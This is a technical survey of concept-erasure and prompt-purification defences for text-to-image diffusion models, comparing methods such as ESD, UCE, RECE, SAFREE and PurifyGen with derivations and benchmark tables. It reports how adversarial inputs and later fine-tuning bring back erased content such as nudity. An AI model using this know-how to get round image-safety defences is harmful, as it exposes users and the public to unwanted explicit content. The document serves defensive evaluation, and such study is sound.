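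ESD-u trains everything except cross-attention and removes the concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. That makes it the better choice for nudity, which often appears without being requested. But it also does more damage to other concepts. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u made pictures in other artists' styles lose some of their character too.

Raising $\eta$ increases both the erasure and the damage. With ESD-u, $\eta=1$ removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. At $\eta=3$ the figures were 88% and 14%, and at $\eta=10$ they were 92% and 34%.

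The same trade-off appeared when the team erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. Before erasure, a classifier recognised the objects 78.2% of the time on average. Afterwards, it recognised the erased object 12.6% of the time and the other nine 63.2% of the time. Erasing the French horn removed it almost completely but made the other objects much harder to recognise. Churches mostly survived erasure, and in some images the model removed the crosses but left the building.

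A short name does not define a concept's boundaries. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for ignoring related concepts, both those that should be erased with the target and those that should be kept. If a developer erases "crane", for example, the loss does not specify whether the model should still draw herons.

### Concept Ablation, Selective Amnesia and MACE

In Concept Ablation, the developer chooses a target concept and an anchor, usually something broader, and trains the model to respond to the target as it would to the anchor. With "bird" as the anchor, a prompt for a crane might then produce some other bird. To remove an artist's style, developers usually train only the cross-attention weights. To remove unsafe content, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, followed the method's documentation and trained the whole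 denoising network.

Selective Amnesia is a method for removing one concept from a generator while keeping the rest. It adapts techniques from continual learning, which studies how a network can learn new things without forgetting old ones.

MACE ("mass concept erasure") combines fine-tuning with direct calculation. It also deals with the traces of a concept that self-attention leaves in the surrounding words. According to *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024), MACE first edits the cross-attention weights so that the surrounding words behave as if the prompt had named something more general. It then trains a small adapter, a set of extra weights, to suppress attention to the concept. A final calculation merges the adapters for up to 100 concepts into one model. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes training one adapter per concept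 as computationally intensive.

Selective Amnesia and MACE had some of the lowest attack success rates in Yoon and colleagues' tests but changed harmless pictures the most. Their FIDs, measured against the original model's output, were 55.0 and 52.2, compared with 31.3 for the closed-form method UCE. MACE lowered the TIFA score from 0.803 to 0.711.

### Solving for the new weights: UCE

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), whose development Gandikota also led, involves no training. It changes only the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. The developer lists the concepts to erase ($E$), a substitute for each, and the concepts to preserve ($P$). The substitute for an artist might be "art", and the substitute for nudity is the empty prompt.

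Let $W_0$ be one of the original matrices, $c_i$ the embedding of a concept to erase, $c_i^*$ the embedding of its substitute and $c_j$ the embedding of a concept to preserve. In the weighted form that Gong and colleagues use, the new matrix $W$ minimises

$$\sum_{i\in E}\|Wc_i - W_0c_i^*\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{j\in P}\|Wc_j - W_0c_j\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\|W-W_0\|_F^2.$$

The first sum is small when the new matrix gives each erased concept the output that its substitute had under the old matrix. The second is small when preserved concepts keep their old outputs. The last term grows with the change in each matrix entry, which discourages changes that neither list requires. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative weights of the terms.

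This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, so it has an exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero and collecting terms gives

$$W = W_0\Big(\sum_{E} c_i^*c_i^{\top} + \lambda_1\sum_{P} c_jc_j^{\top} + \lambda_2 I\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^{\top} + \lambda_1\sum_{P} c_jc_j^{\top} + \lambda_2 I\Big)^{-1}.$$

The two brackets differ only in their first sum. If every substitute were identical to its concept, the brackets would cancel and the matrix would stay the same.

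The simplest case shows how the edit affects wording that is not on any list. With a single concept $c$ to erase and nothing to preserve, the new output for any other embedding $x$ is

$$Wx = W_0\left(x + \frac{c^{\top}x}{\|c\|^2+\lambda_2}\,(c^*-c)\right).$$

The edited model responds to $x$ as if a fraction of the step from the concept to its substitute had been added to $x$. If $x$ and $c$ have the same length and $\lambda_2$ is small, this fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. A paraphrase with a cosine of 0.9 gets nine tenths of the correction, and an embedding at right angles to $c$ gets none. UCE can therefore catch new wording for a listed concept if the encoder places it nearby. It also disturbs harmless concepts with nearby embeddings, which is why the preserve list matters. It does little to prevent harmful images from prompts whose wording is unlike anything on the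 list of concepts to erase.

The damage also grows as more concepts are erased. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest. With 100 artists erased, the CLIP score on everyday captions was 30.1, close to the original model's 31.3. With 500 erased, it fell to 21.1, and the FID rose from about 15 to 72. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a later method, EMCID, combines self-distillation with closed-form updates and scales to more than 1,000 simultaneous changes.

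### Training against prompts nobody has written yet

Gong and colleagues showed that after UCE erases the word "nudity", other embeddings can still make the edited model produce nude images. Their method, RECE, looks for such embeddings and erases them too. After an ordinary UCE edit, it calculates which embedding in the edited model comes closest to producing the keys and values that the erased concept produced before the edit. A second edit redirects that embedding to the harmless substitute, and the cycle repeats. The team used three rounds for unsafe content and one for artists' styles.

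The first version of the method badly damaged pictures of unrelated subjects. The solution was to penalise the length of the derived embedding, because erasing a shorter vector changes the matrix less. With this penalty, the count of exposed body parts on I2P was 66, against 186 for UCE and 646 for the undefended model. The FID relative to the original model's pictures was 2.82, slightly higher than UCE's 1.82 but well below Concept Ablation's 7.87 and Selective Amnesia's 17.34 in the same experiment. But each round finds only the best-matching embedding for each concept, so others that work almost as well may remain.

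AdvUnlearn applies a similar idea to gradient training. It builds on ESD and uses adversarial training, alternating between searching for inputs that still bring the concept back and training the model to resist them. To limit the damage, it penalises differences between the new model and the original on a set of harmless concepts. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn was most robust when it erased concepts in the text encoder rather than in the other parts of the generator tested.

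Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, also train against adversarial prompts, but put the erasure in a small add-on module. They aim to cover "any paraphrased or learned prompts". This kind of training teaches the model to resist more inputs, but it can't show that the model resists all of them, because the search during training covers only some of the possible inputs.

### Whether the concept is gone

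A model that no longer draws a church when asked may have lost the ability, or it may have learned to avoid drawing churches. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested which had happened. They erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods, then tried to bring each concept back. In one test, they searched for an input that would make the erased model generate the concept. In another, they used the erased model to finish an image that the original model had begun.

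| Share of images in which a classifier recognised the concept | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, optimised input | Erased concept, image begun by the original | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
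| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All six methods seem to have worked on ordinary prompts, but their results differed on the other tests. UCE and ESD-x, which change only cross-attention, mostly made the concept harder to elicit. Gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to get worse at generating the concept, came closest to removing it.

The last row shows that the same search recovered almost nothing after gradient ascent. This is good reason to doubt that the search is powerful enough to force almost any picture out of any model, regardless of what the weights contain. The models from which it recovered a church must have kept something in their weights that it could use.

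Thorough removal also made the model worse at generating unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised these in only about 52% of images after gradient ascent and 53% after STEREO, which combines adversarial prompt search with fine-tuning, compared with 75% after UCE. Lu and colleagues suggest that the more aggressive methods distort neighbouring concepts along with the target.

RECE's measured robustness depends heavily on the test. Against UnlearnDiffAtk, a common attack for evaluating erasure, its recovery rate was 7.2%, compared with 26.8% for UCE. Against the optimised inputs in the table, RECE's rate was 58.2%. A developer who had run only the first test would have been far too confident in RECE. The experiments did not cover nudity or violence, which are less closely tied to particular words than "golf ball" or "Picasso", so the figures may not apply to them.

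### The return of erased concepts

Users of open models often fine-tune them to draw their own dog or imitate a house style. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that this can accidentally restore concepts that had been erased from the model. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned it on images of the same general type that didn't include those concepts. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities.

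| Harmful or erased content, before → after fine-tuning | 100 celebrities | Three kinds of object | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

ESD lost almost all of its erasure of celebrities and objects. Much of the erased content also returned with four other fine-tuning methods. UCE barely changed, and MACE, which combines fine-tuning with closed-form editing, fell in between. The last column needs some care, because UCE had left 65% of the unsafe content in place from the start, so fine-tuning had little to restore.

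Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE's erasure lasts because the method maps the concept directly to a more general one and edits only cross-attention. They also found that, after fine-tuning, a model asked for an aeroplane, which it was still supposed to draw, sometimes drew an erased object such as a car. This happened with UCE, ESD and MACE in at least one experiment each.

To explain the returns, the researchers analysed a simplified, linear diffusion model. They derived a lower bound on how strongly later training pushes the weights back towards an erased concept:

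$$\|P_C\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_t\|_F \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}.$$

The left side is the part of the training gradient that lies in the erased subspace $C$. On the right, $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap between $C$ and any of the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights. This makes $\gamma$ zero if even one of those directions is at right angles to $C$, so the bound is weaker than the researchers' conclusion that any overlap makes some return inevitable. Real generators are also far from linear.

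Newer methods have reduced the problem without ending it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then taught the model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. After fine-tuning with DreamBooth, a common technique, the attack success rate on ordinary gun prompts rose from 2% to 24% for ESD and from 8% to 10% for UCE. Under the UnlearnDiffAtk attack, UCE's rate rose from 36% to 48%, so its erasure had weakened in a way that ordinary prompts hardly revealed. But under the P4D attack, ESD's rate fell from 47% to 24%.

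The same paper proposes SHACE, which identifies 30 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) that tend to stay stable during fine-tuning, and avoids changing them during erasure. After fine-tuning, the rate on ordinary prompts rose from 0% to 6% with SHACE, and from 0% to 34% when the same procedure protected no heads. Protecting 30 random heads worked about as well on this measure (2% to 4%). Erasure with random heads protected was much weaker against UnlearnDiffAtk, but this was already true before fine-tuning. Limiting which heads the erasure changes seems to help it last, but the benefit of choosing the most stable heads is less clear.

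Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE, like the older methods, is not guaranteed to withstand deliberate retraining on the erased concept. Later evidence contradicts the original ESD paper's claim that erasure is permanent and that users cannot circumvent it even with access to the weights.

### How heavy is retraining?

Cao and colleagues call retraining "computationally heavy" and present their purifier, PurifyGen, as a lighter alternative, but the timings in their paper make the comparison less one-sided. The table combines these timings with Yoon and colleagues' figures, for removing nudity on a single A6000 graphics card with 100 denoising steps per image.

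| Method | Preparation | Time per image | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | about 4,500 s | 6.78 s | 94.65% |
| Concept Ablation | about 484 s | 5.94 s | 2.23% |
| RECE | about 3 s | 6.80 s | 2.23% |
| UCE | about 1 s | 6.78 s | 2.23% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (strongest setting) | none | 9.82 s | 0% |
| SAFREE | none | 9.85 s | 0% |
| PurifyGen | none | 9.83 s | 0% |

The first six rows are identical in the two papers, so they probably come from one set of measurements. ESD's share of changed weights suggests the experimenters used ESD-u, which trains everything outside cross-attention.

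Training a model again from scratch can fairly be called "heavy". Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours, while ESD takes 4,500 seconds (75 minutes), roughly 120,000 times less computing time, ignoring differences between graphics cards. The description does not fit UCE or RECE at all.

Purifiers avoid the preparation but add about three seconds to every picture. The number of images after which ESD becomes cheaper than SAFREE is

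$$\frac{4500}{9.85-6.78} \approx 1{,}466.$$

Against PurifyGen, the break-even point is about 1,475 images, which one card would reach after roughly four hours of continuous work. Concept Ablation overtakes SAFREE after about 124 images. UCE and RECE overtake it on the first image, since RECE's three seconds of editing plus 6.80 seconds of generation is still less than SAFREE's 9.85 seconds.

These calculations are approximate. Editing doesn't change the size of the network, so all four edited models should run at the same speed, yet Concept Ablation is 0.84 seconds faster than ESD. If an edited model's true running time is 5.94 seconds, ESD breaks even after about 1,150 images instead.

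For a large service, the time per image matters far more than the preparation time. At the 3 billion images a week that OpenAI reports, an extra 3.07 seconds per image would keep about 15,000 A6000 cards running continuously. OpenAI's models and hardware are different, so this figure gives only a sense of scale. For a hobbyist who makes a few hundred images, SAFREE takes less total time than ESD but more than UCE.

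These figures are also based on erasing a single concept once. Cao and colleagues object that developers must retrain whenever a new kind of harmful content appears, whereas the operator of a purifier can add a phrase to a list. If each new concept needed a full ESD run, 100 concepts would take 125 hours, and the break-even point would rise to about 147,000 images.

Some methods need less work for each added concept. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), which tests erasing concepts one after another, each request takes 200 training steps with ESD, 100 with Concept Ablation and a single calculation with UCE. Repeated erasure can also damage the model before the budget runs out. Gandikota and colleagues found that erasing artists one after another with ESD, at 1,000 steps each, did so much damage that they instead limited ESD to 1,000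 steps for the whole list.

The editing or retraining has to be repeated for each new generator, and sometimes the method itself has to change first. UCE needs only a fresh calculation if the new model has the same kind of cross-attention matrices. ESD's loss assumes a network that predicts noise, and *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes the method as "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching. By August 2026, *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) had described a version of the loss that works on the direction from noise to image. The obstacle was therefore an engineering one, but the method still had to be rewritten before the 75-minute retraining could begin.

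## Token-level purification by projection in SAFREE and PurifyGen

SAFREE and PurifyGen treat meanings as directions in embedding space. The part of a word's embedding that lies along the directions of a few harmful phrases counts as harmful, and a program can subtract it before the embedding reaches the denoising network. Yoon and colleagues presented SAFREE at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and Cao and colleagues presented PurifyGen at ACM Multimedia that October.

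The subtraction is nearly the same operation as UCE's edit to the weights. In UCE's formula for erasing a single concept $c$, setting the substitute to zero and ignoring $\lambda_2$ gives

$$Wx = W_0\left(x - \frac{c^{\top}x}{\|c\|^2}\,c\right).$$

This removes the component of $x$ along $c$ and passes the rest to the original matrix $W_0$. UCE makes the change permanent and applies it to every word of every prompt. A purifier applies it to one prompt at a time, and only to the words it classifies as harmful. SAFREE and PurifyGen differ in how they identify those words and in what they do with a word after removing its harmful part.

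### How SAFREE finds harmful words

SAFREE starts from phrases that the operator writes, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. Placed side by side, the embeddings of $K$ phrases, with $D$ numbers each, form the columns of a $D \times K$ matrix $C$. All the combinations of these columns make up the concept subspace, which Yoon and colleagues call the toxic subspace. The matrix

$$P_C = C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

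splits any embedding $p$ into two parts. $P_C\,p$ lies inside the toxic subspace, and $(I-P_C)\,p$ lies outside it, at right angles. ($I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.)

SAFREE then leaves out each token of the prompt in turn. It averages the embeddings of the remaining tokens to get $\bar p_{\setminus i}$, and measures how much of that average lies outside the toxic subspace:

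$$d_i = \big\|(I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\big\|.$$

Leaving out a harmful word should move the average away from the toxic subspace and make $d_i$ larger. SAFREE flags token $i$ if

$$d_i > (1+\alpha)\,\underset{j\ne i}{\text{mean}}\; d_j.$$

Yoon and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.01$ in all their experiments, so the threshold for a token is a distance only 1% above the average for the other tokens.

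As a simplified example, suppose embeddings have three dimensions instead of the 768 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The toxic list has one phrase, with the embedding $(1,0,0)$, and the prompt has two tokens, "man" and "killed".

| Token left out | Its embedding | Average of what remains | Part outside the toxic subspace | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "killed" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) | (0, 0.9, 0.4) | 0.985 |
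| "man" | (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0) | 0.600 |

SAFREE flags "killed", because 0.985 is more than 1.01 × 0.6. It doesn't flag "man", because 0.6 is less than 1.01 × 0.985.

The two distances differ by a factor of 1.64 here, far more than the 1% threshold, but the factor would be smaller in a longer prompt because each word has less effect on the average. If the prompt had nine tokens like "man" and one "killed", the factor would be only 1.05.

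The threshold is relative to the rest of the prompt, so SAFREE can also flag words in a prompt that contains nothing harmful. Suppose the prompt is "man" and "pond", and "pond" has the embedding $(0.1, 0.6, 0.3)$. Both words have the same small toxic part, 0.1. The distance is 0.985 without "pond" and 0.671 without "man", so SAFREE flags "pond" only because its embedding is shorter.

*InGuard*, whose purification step builds on SAFREE, warns that a large distance in this kind of score is "not a direct measure of the replaced token's toxicity". In SAFREE's published description, the averaging that leaves a token out takes place after the text encoder has run, when self-attention may already have spread some of the meaning of "killed" to "man". InGuard instead replaces the token in the prompt and runs the encoder again, which removes those traces but takes one encoding per token.

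A second objection in *InGuard* is that a hard threshold treats two almost identical tokens very differently. A token just below the threshold keeps its entire harmful part, while one just above it loses everything that the projection removes. InGuard instead mixes the original and projected embeddings in proportions that change smoothly with the score, with equal parts of each at the threshold.

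### What SAFREE does to a flagged word

The obvious way to deal with a flagged word is to delete it or put a blank token in its place. Yoon and colleagues argue that this disrupts the sentence and makes the picture worse, especially when the prompt was harmless to begin with. They replace the token's embedding with

$$p_{\text{proj}} = P_{\mathcal I}\,(I-P_C)\,p.$$

The factor $(I-P_C)$ removes the toxic part, and $P_{\mathcal I}$ then projects the result onto what Yoon and colleagues call the input space. This space contains all linear combinations of the leave-one-out averages. For a prompt with two or more tokens, these are the same as all linear combinations of its token embeddings. The second projection therefore keeps the new embedding close to the prompt's original subject.

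For "killed", the first step turns $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ into $(0, 0.6, 0)$. No combination of "man" and "killed" gives exactly that vector. The closest one is about

$$(0.077,\ 0.497,\ 0.213),$$

which is 0.53 times "man" plus 0.03 times "killed". SAFREE has in effect replaced "killed" with a faint second copy of "man".

The first step reduced the toxic part from 0.8 to zero, and the projection back into the prompt's own space raised it to 0.077, about a tenth of the original. The amount restored depends on the other words in the prompt. If a third token pointed out of the plane that contains "man" and "killed", the three together could produce $(0, 0.6, 0)$ exactly, and no toxic part would return.

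InGuard avoids the problem by reversing the order and removing the toxic part last, which gives $(0, 0.6, 0)$ in this example. Reversing the order in SAFREE would make the first projection pointless, because each token already lies in the space its own prompt defines. In InGuard that projection can still have an effect, because the space comes from separately encoded versions of the prompt.

Projection also limits the damage from false alarms. In the harmless prompt, SAFREE would change "pond" only slightly, from $(0.1, 0.6, 0.3)$ to about $(0.047, 0.616, 0.253)$, because its toxic part is small. Replacing the token with a blank one would remove the pond from the prompt.

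### Filtered steps and damped frequencies

SAFREE doesn't use the new embeddings throughout the denoising. It calculates a cut-off from how much the projection changed the prompt:

$$t' = \gamma\cdot\text{sigmoid}\big(1-\cos(p,\,p_{\text{proj}})\big), \qquad \gamma = 10.$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The generator uses the filtered prompt up to step $t'$, rounded to a whole number, and then switches to the original prompt, including the word "killed". Yoon and colleagues number their starting noise 0, so the filtered prompt presumably guides the first steps, in which the composition takes shape.

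The filter always covers five, six or seven of the 50 or so steps in a typical run. If the projection changes nothing, the cosine is 1, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and $t'$ is 5. Removing part of a vector and projecting the rest back into the prompt's own space can turn it by at most a right angle, so the cosine can't fall below zero and $t'$ can't exceed 7.3. For "man" and "killed" together, the cosine is 0.84 and $t'$ is 5.4, which rounds to 5, the same number of steps as for a harmless prompt that the projection barely changes. The mechanism is supposed to filter harmful prompts for longer, but a prompt must lose a good deal of its meaning (a cosine below about 0.8) to get even one extra step.

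SAFREE's last component works inside the denoising network. It computes the network's internal features twice, once with the original prompt and once with the filtered one, and applies a Fourier transform to both. This separates the low frequencies, which carry broad patterns such as layout, style and colour, from fine detail. SAFREE then compares the low-frequency values from the two versions, multiplies some of those from the filtered version by a factor below 1, and transforms the result back.

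The paper's text describes reducing the filtered version's values where they are lower than the original's, but its equation reduces them where they are higher. The equation is more likely to be right, because the aim stated in the same passage is to weaken low-frequency features that the filtered prompt accentuates. After the cut-off, the two versions are identical, so the damping has no effect.

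### Projection against blank tokens

Yoon and colleagues switched these components on and off in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested each version on P4D and MMA-Diffusion.

| Version of SAFREE | ASR on P4D | ASR on MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.7% | 95.7% | – | 31.3 |
| Blank tokens in place of flagged ones | 43.0% | 51.2% | 37.6 | 30.9 |
| Projection | 41.7% | 59.7% | 36.5 | 31.1 |
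| Projection, limited steps | 46.1% | 59.8% | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| Projection, damped frequencies | 41.0% | 58.8% | 42.2 | 30.7 |
| All components | 38.4% | 58.5% | 36.4 | 31.1 |

Most of SAFREE's protection comes from finding the right tokens. On P4D, replacing the flagged tokens with blanks works about as well as projecting them. Blanks work clearly better on MMA-Diffusion, where they let through 51.2% of the prompts, compared with 58.5% for the complete method.

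The reason to use projection is therefore picture quality, but its measured advantage there is small. Blank tokens raised the FID by 1.1 points and lowered the CLIP score by 0.2. Since the FID was computed from only 1,000 images, a one-point difference may not mean much. An operator who cared mainly about adversarial prompts could reasonably prefer blank tokens.

Limiting the filter to a few steps raised the ASR on P4D by 4.4 points and left it practically unchanged on MMA-Diffusion. That is a modest loss if the filter otherwise runs at every step, and it suggests that the filtered steps have the most influence on whether an image becomes explicit. In contrast, the milder settings of Safe Latent Diffusion leave the first steps unchanged.

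In the last two rows, which both use damping, limiting the steps lowered the ASR on P4D from 41.0% to 38.4%, although the filter was presumably active for less of the run. It also lowered the FID from 42.2 to 36.4. The improvement in quality makes sense, because damping at every step would affect much more of the picture. The drop in ASR is harder to explain. Nothing in the description of the method shows why less filtering should be safer, and the difference may be partly chance.

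### PurifyGen's second list

PurifyGen adds a list of clean phrases. As examples, Cao and colleagues suggest "purity" and "modesty". The clean phrases form a second matrix, $R$, with its own projection $P_R$. For each token, PurifyGen measures how much lies outside each subspace:

$$d_C(p) = \|(I-P_C)\,p\|, \qquad d_R(p) = \|(I-P_R)\,p\|.$$

It labels the token risky if $d_C \le d_R$, meaning that the token is at least as close to the toxic list as to the clean one. (These formulas and the one for purification below give the intended operations. The printed versions contain errors.)

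In the example, let the clean direction be $(0,1,0)$. For "killed", $d_C$ is 0.6 and $d_R$ is 0.8, so the token is risky. For "man", $d_C$ is 0.985 and $d_R$ is 0.412, so it is safe. PurifyGen classifies both tokens the same way as SAFREE, but it assesses each token by its own embedding, without comparing it with the rest of the prompt.

PurifyGen would classify tokens the same way if it measured the part of each token's vector inside the toxic and clean subspaces instead of the part outside. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole, so a token with less outside the toxic subspace than outside the clean one also has more inside the toxic subspace than inside the clean one. Cao and colleagues justify measuring the outside part by arguing that plain cosine similarity to toxic phrases is unreliable. With one phrase on each list, however,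 the rule amounts to comparing two cosines, ignoring their signs. Any advantage PurifyGen has over plain cosine similarity must come from combining several phrases into a subspace and from having a clean list for comparison.

The comparison can also miss a token with a strong toxic part if its clean part is slightly stronger. PurifyGen would count a token with the embedding $(0.6, 0.65, 0.4)$ as safe and leave all of its toxic part in place.

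The verdicts also depend on the relative sizes of the lists. Adding a phrase to the toxic list can enlarge the toxic subspace but never shrink it, so $d_C$ either falls or stays the same. An operator who keeps adding harmful phrases without adding clean ones will therefore label more and more tokens risky, including words unrelated to the new phrases.

For a risky token, PurifyGen removes the toxic part and then adds the token's projection onto the clean subspace:

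$$p^{*} = (I-P_C)\,p + P_R\,p.$$

Safe tokens keep their original embeddings. For "killed", both terms are $(0, 0.6, 0)$, and the sum is $(0, 1.2, 0)$. The toxic part is gone, but the clean part has doubled, because the first step kept it and the second step added it again.

An embedding's length also affects how strongly the word influences the picture, because it scales the word's key and value. SAFREE shortened the embedding of "killed" from 1 to about 0.55, which weakens its influence. PurifyGen lengthened it to 1.2 and pointed it entirely in the clean direction. Cao and colleagues intend this step to reinforce safe meaning, and a purified word may influence the picture more than the original did.

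This example is kind to PurifyGen because the toxic and clean directions are at right angles. Real phrases need not be, and words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences. Suppose the clean direction were $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. PurifyGen would still flag only "killed", but the projection onto the clean subspace would be $(0.288, 0, 0.384)$, and the final embedding would be

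$$(0.288,\ 0.6,\ 0.384).$$

More than a third of the toxic part would have returned through the clean list. Removing the toxic part after adding the clean projection, instead of before, would prevent this.

Cao and colleagues also mention a third category, unsafe prompts, which PurifyGen blocks instead of purifying. Their rule classifies tokens only as risky or safe, and they give no threshold at which a prompt becomes unsafe.

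### Errors in PurifyGen's equations

As printed, PurifyGen's equations would not purify anything. The most serious error is in the step that should remove the toxic part. Cao and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition to $C$, which produces a set of directions $U$ at right angles to one another. They discard the directions that belong to the toxic subspace, keep the rest as $\hat U$, and define

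$$V = \hat U \hat U^{\top}.$$

This matrix already does the job, since multiplying an embedding by $V$ keeps only the part outside the toxic subspace. In the example,

$$V = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad V\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0.6\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

But the next equation defines the purified token as $(I - VV^{\top})\,p$. Because $V$ is a projection, $VV^{\top}$ equals $V$, and $I - V$ is the projection onto the toxic subspace. The equation keeps what it should remove, and turns "killed" into $(0.8, 0, 0)$. The corrected version is

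$$p^{\text{purification}} = Vp = (I-P_C)\,p,$$

which is the first half of SAFREE's projection. The printed formula would be correct if the columns of $V$ were the toxic directions themselves, so Cao and colleagues may have mixed up two standard ways of writing the same operation.

Several of the other formulas combine matrices whose dimensions do not match:

- **The distances.** The printed formulas subtract the $D \times K$ matrix $C$ from the $D \times D$ identity matrix, which is possible only if the list has as many phrases as an embedding has numbers. $P_C$ should take the place of $C$, and likewise for $R$. The results are also vectors, while the rule for risky tokens compares them as single numbers, so the formulas need lengths.
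- **The null space.** Cao and colleagues define it as the set of vectors $x$ with $Cx = 0$. Such vectors have $K$ entries, one per phrase, so a token embedding with $D$ entries can't belong to the set. The condition should be $C^{\top}x = 0$.
- **The clean projection.** The printed formula is $p_i R^{\top}(R^{\top})^{\dagger}R$, where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that are not square. With $R$ as Cao and colleagues define it, the product fails whether $p_i$ is a row or a column. The correct form for a column is $P_R\,p = RR^{\dagger}p$.

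The table compares what each version would do to "killed", with the clean direction at $(0,1,0)$.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Original embedding | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| SAFREE | (0.077, 0.497, 0.213) |
| InGuard's order of projections | (0, 0.6, 0) |
| PurifyGen's removal step, as printed | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| The same, plus a corrected clean projection | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| PurifyGen as intended | (0, 1.2, 0) |

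In the fifth row, correcting only the clean projection returns the input embedding unchanged. The first term keeps the toxic part and the second adds the clean part, and the embedding of "killed" is the sum of these two parts.

Some of the multiplications in PurifyGen's printed equations are impossible, so the software behind the experiments must differ from the paper. It probably also removes the toxic part correctly, given how far the reported attack success rates fell. But anyone who implements PurifyGen from the paper has to correct the equations first, and they can be corrected in more than one way. For example, the toxic part could be removed before or after adding the clean projection.

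### PurifyGen's ablation

Cao and colleagues tested versions of PurifyGen with one of its three components missing. The first identifies risky tokens, the second removes the toxic part, and the third adds the clean projection.

| Version of PurifyGen | ASR on P4D | ASR on MMA-Diffusion | ASR on Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without choosing tokens | 42.5% | 61.3% | 28.5% | 139.2 | 28.0 |
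| Without removing the toxic part | 42.8% | 58.3% | 29.5% | 136.9 | 29.6 |
| Without the clean projection | 41.2% | 59.5% | 29.5% | 137.4 | 29.1 |
| All components | 37.7% | 55.0% | 12.6% | 134.2 | 30.1 |

The full version did best on every measure, and the largest gain was on Ring-A-Bell, where the ASR fell by more than half. Cao and colleagues conclude that the components reinforce one another.

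Some results in the table are hard to reconcile with how the method works. Without the first component, PurifyGen presumably purifies every token, including all the risky ones. This should lower picture quality, as it did, but surprisingly the attacks also succeeded more often. Oddly, removing the toxic part also seems to matter no more than adding the clean projection, as the ASR on Ring-A-Bell was the same 29.5% whichever of the two was left out.

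The row without the clean projection also nearly duplicates the results that Cao and colleagues list for SAFREE in their main comparison. The P4D, Ring-A-Bell and FID scores are identical, and the CLIP scores agree after rounding. Only the MMA-Diffusion scores differ, at 59.5% and 58.5%. Independent runs would be unlikely to match so closely. Although this version of PurifyGen and SAFREE both flag tokens and project them away from a toxic subspace, they flag tokens by different rules, and SAFREE has further components that act during denoising. The row may therefore contain SAFREE's results in place of PurifyGen's.

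That would make the value of the clean list uncertain. Yoon and colleagues measured 11.4% for SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell, which is lower than the 12.6% for the complete PurifyGen. If the starting point was 11.4% rather than 29.5%, there was no improvement on that test to credit to the clean list.

The FID column is also a poor guide to quality. In the same paper, Stable Diffusion without any defence has an FID of 163.5, so by this measure every version of PurifyGen made ordinary pictures better. By CLIP score, the full method made them worse, with 30.1 against 31.3 for the undefended model.

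### Changes to pictures that needed no purification

An experiment on artists' styles better shows how selective the two methods are. Yoon and colleagues set each defence to remove Van Gogh's style, then generated pictures in his style and in those of four other well-known artists. GPT-4o chose the most likely artist for each picture from five names, so random guessing would score 20%. Yoon's team also used LPIPS, which is zero for identical images, to measure how much each picture differed visually from the undefended model's version. Cao and colleagues later added PurifyGen to the comparison.

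| Defence set to remove Van Gogh | Van Gogh recognised | Other artists recognised | LPIPS, Van Gogh | LPIPS, other artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | – | – |
| UCE | 95% | 98% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| RECE | 80% | 93% | 0.31 | 0.08 |
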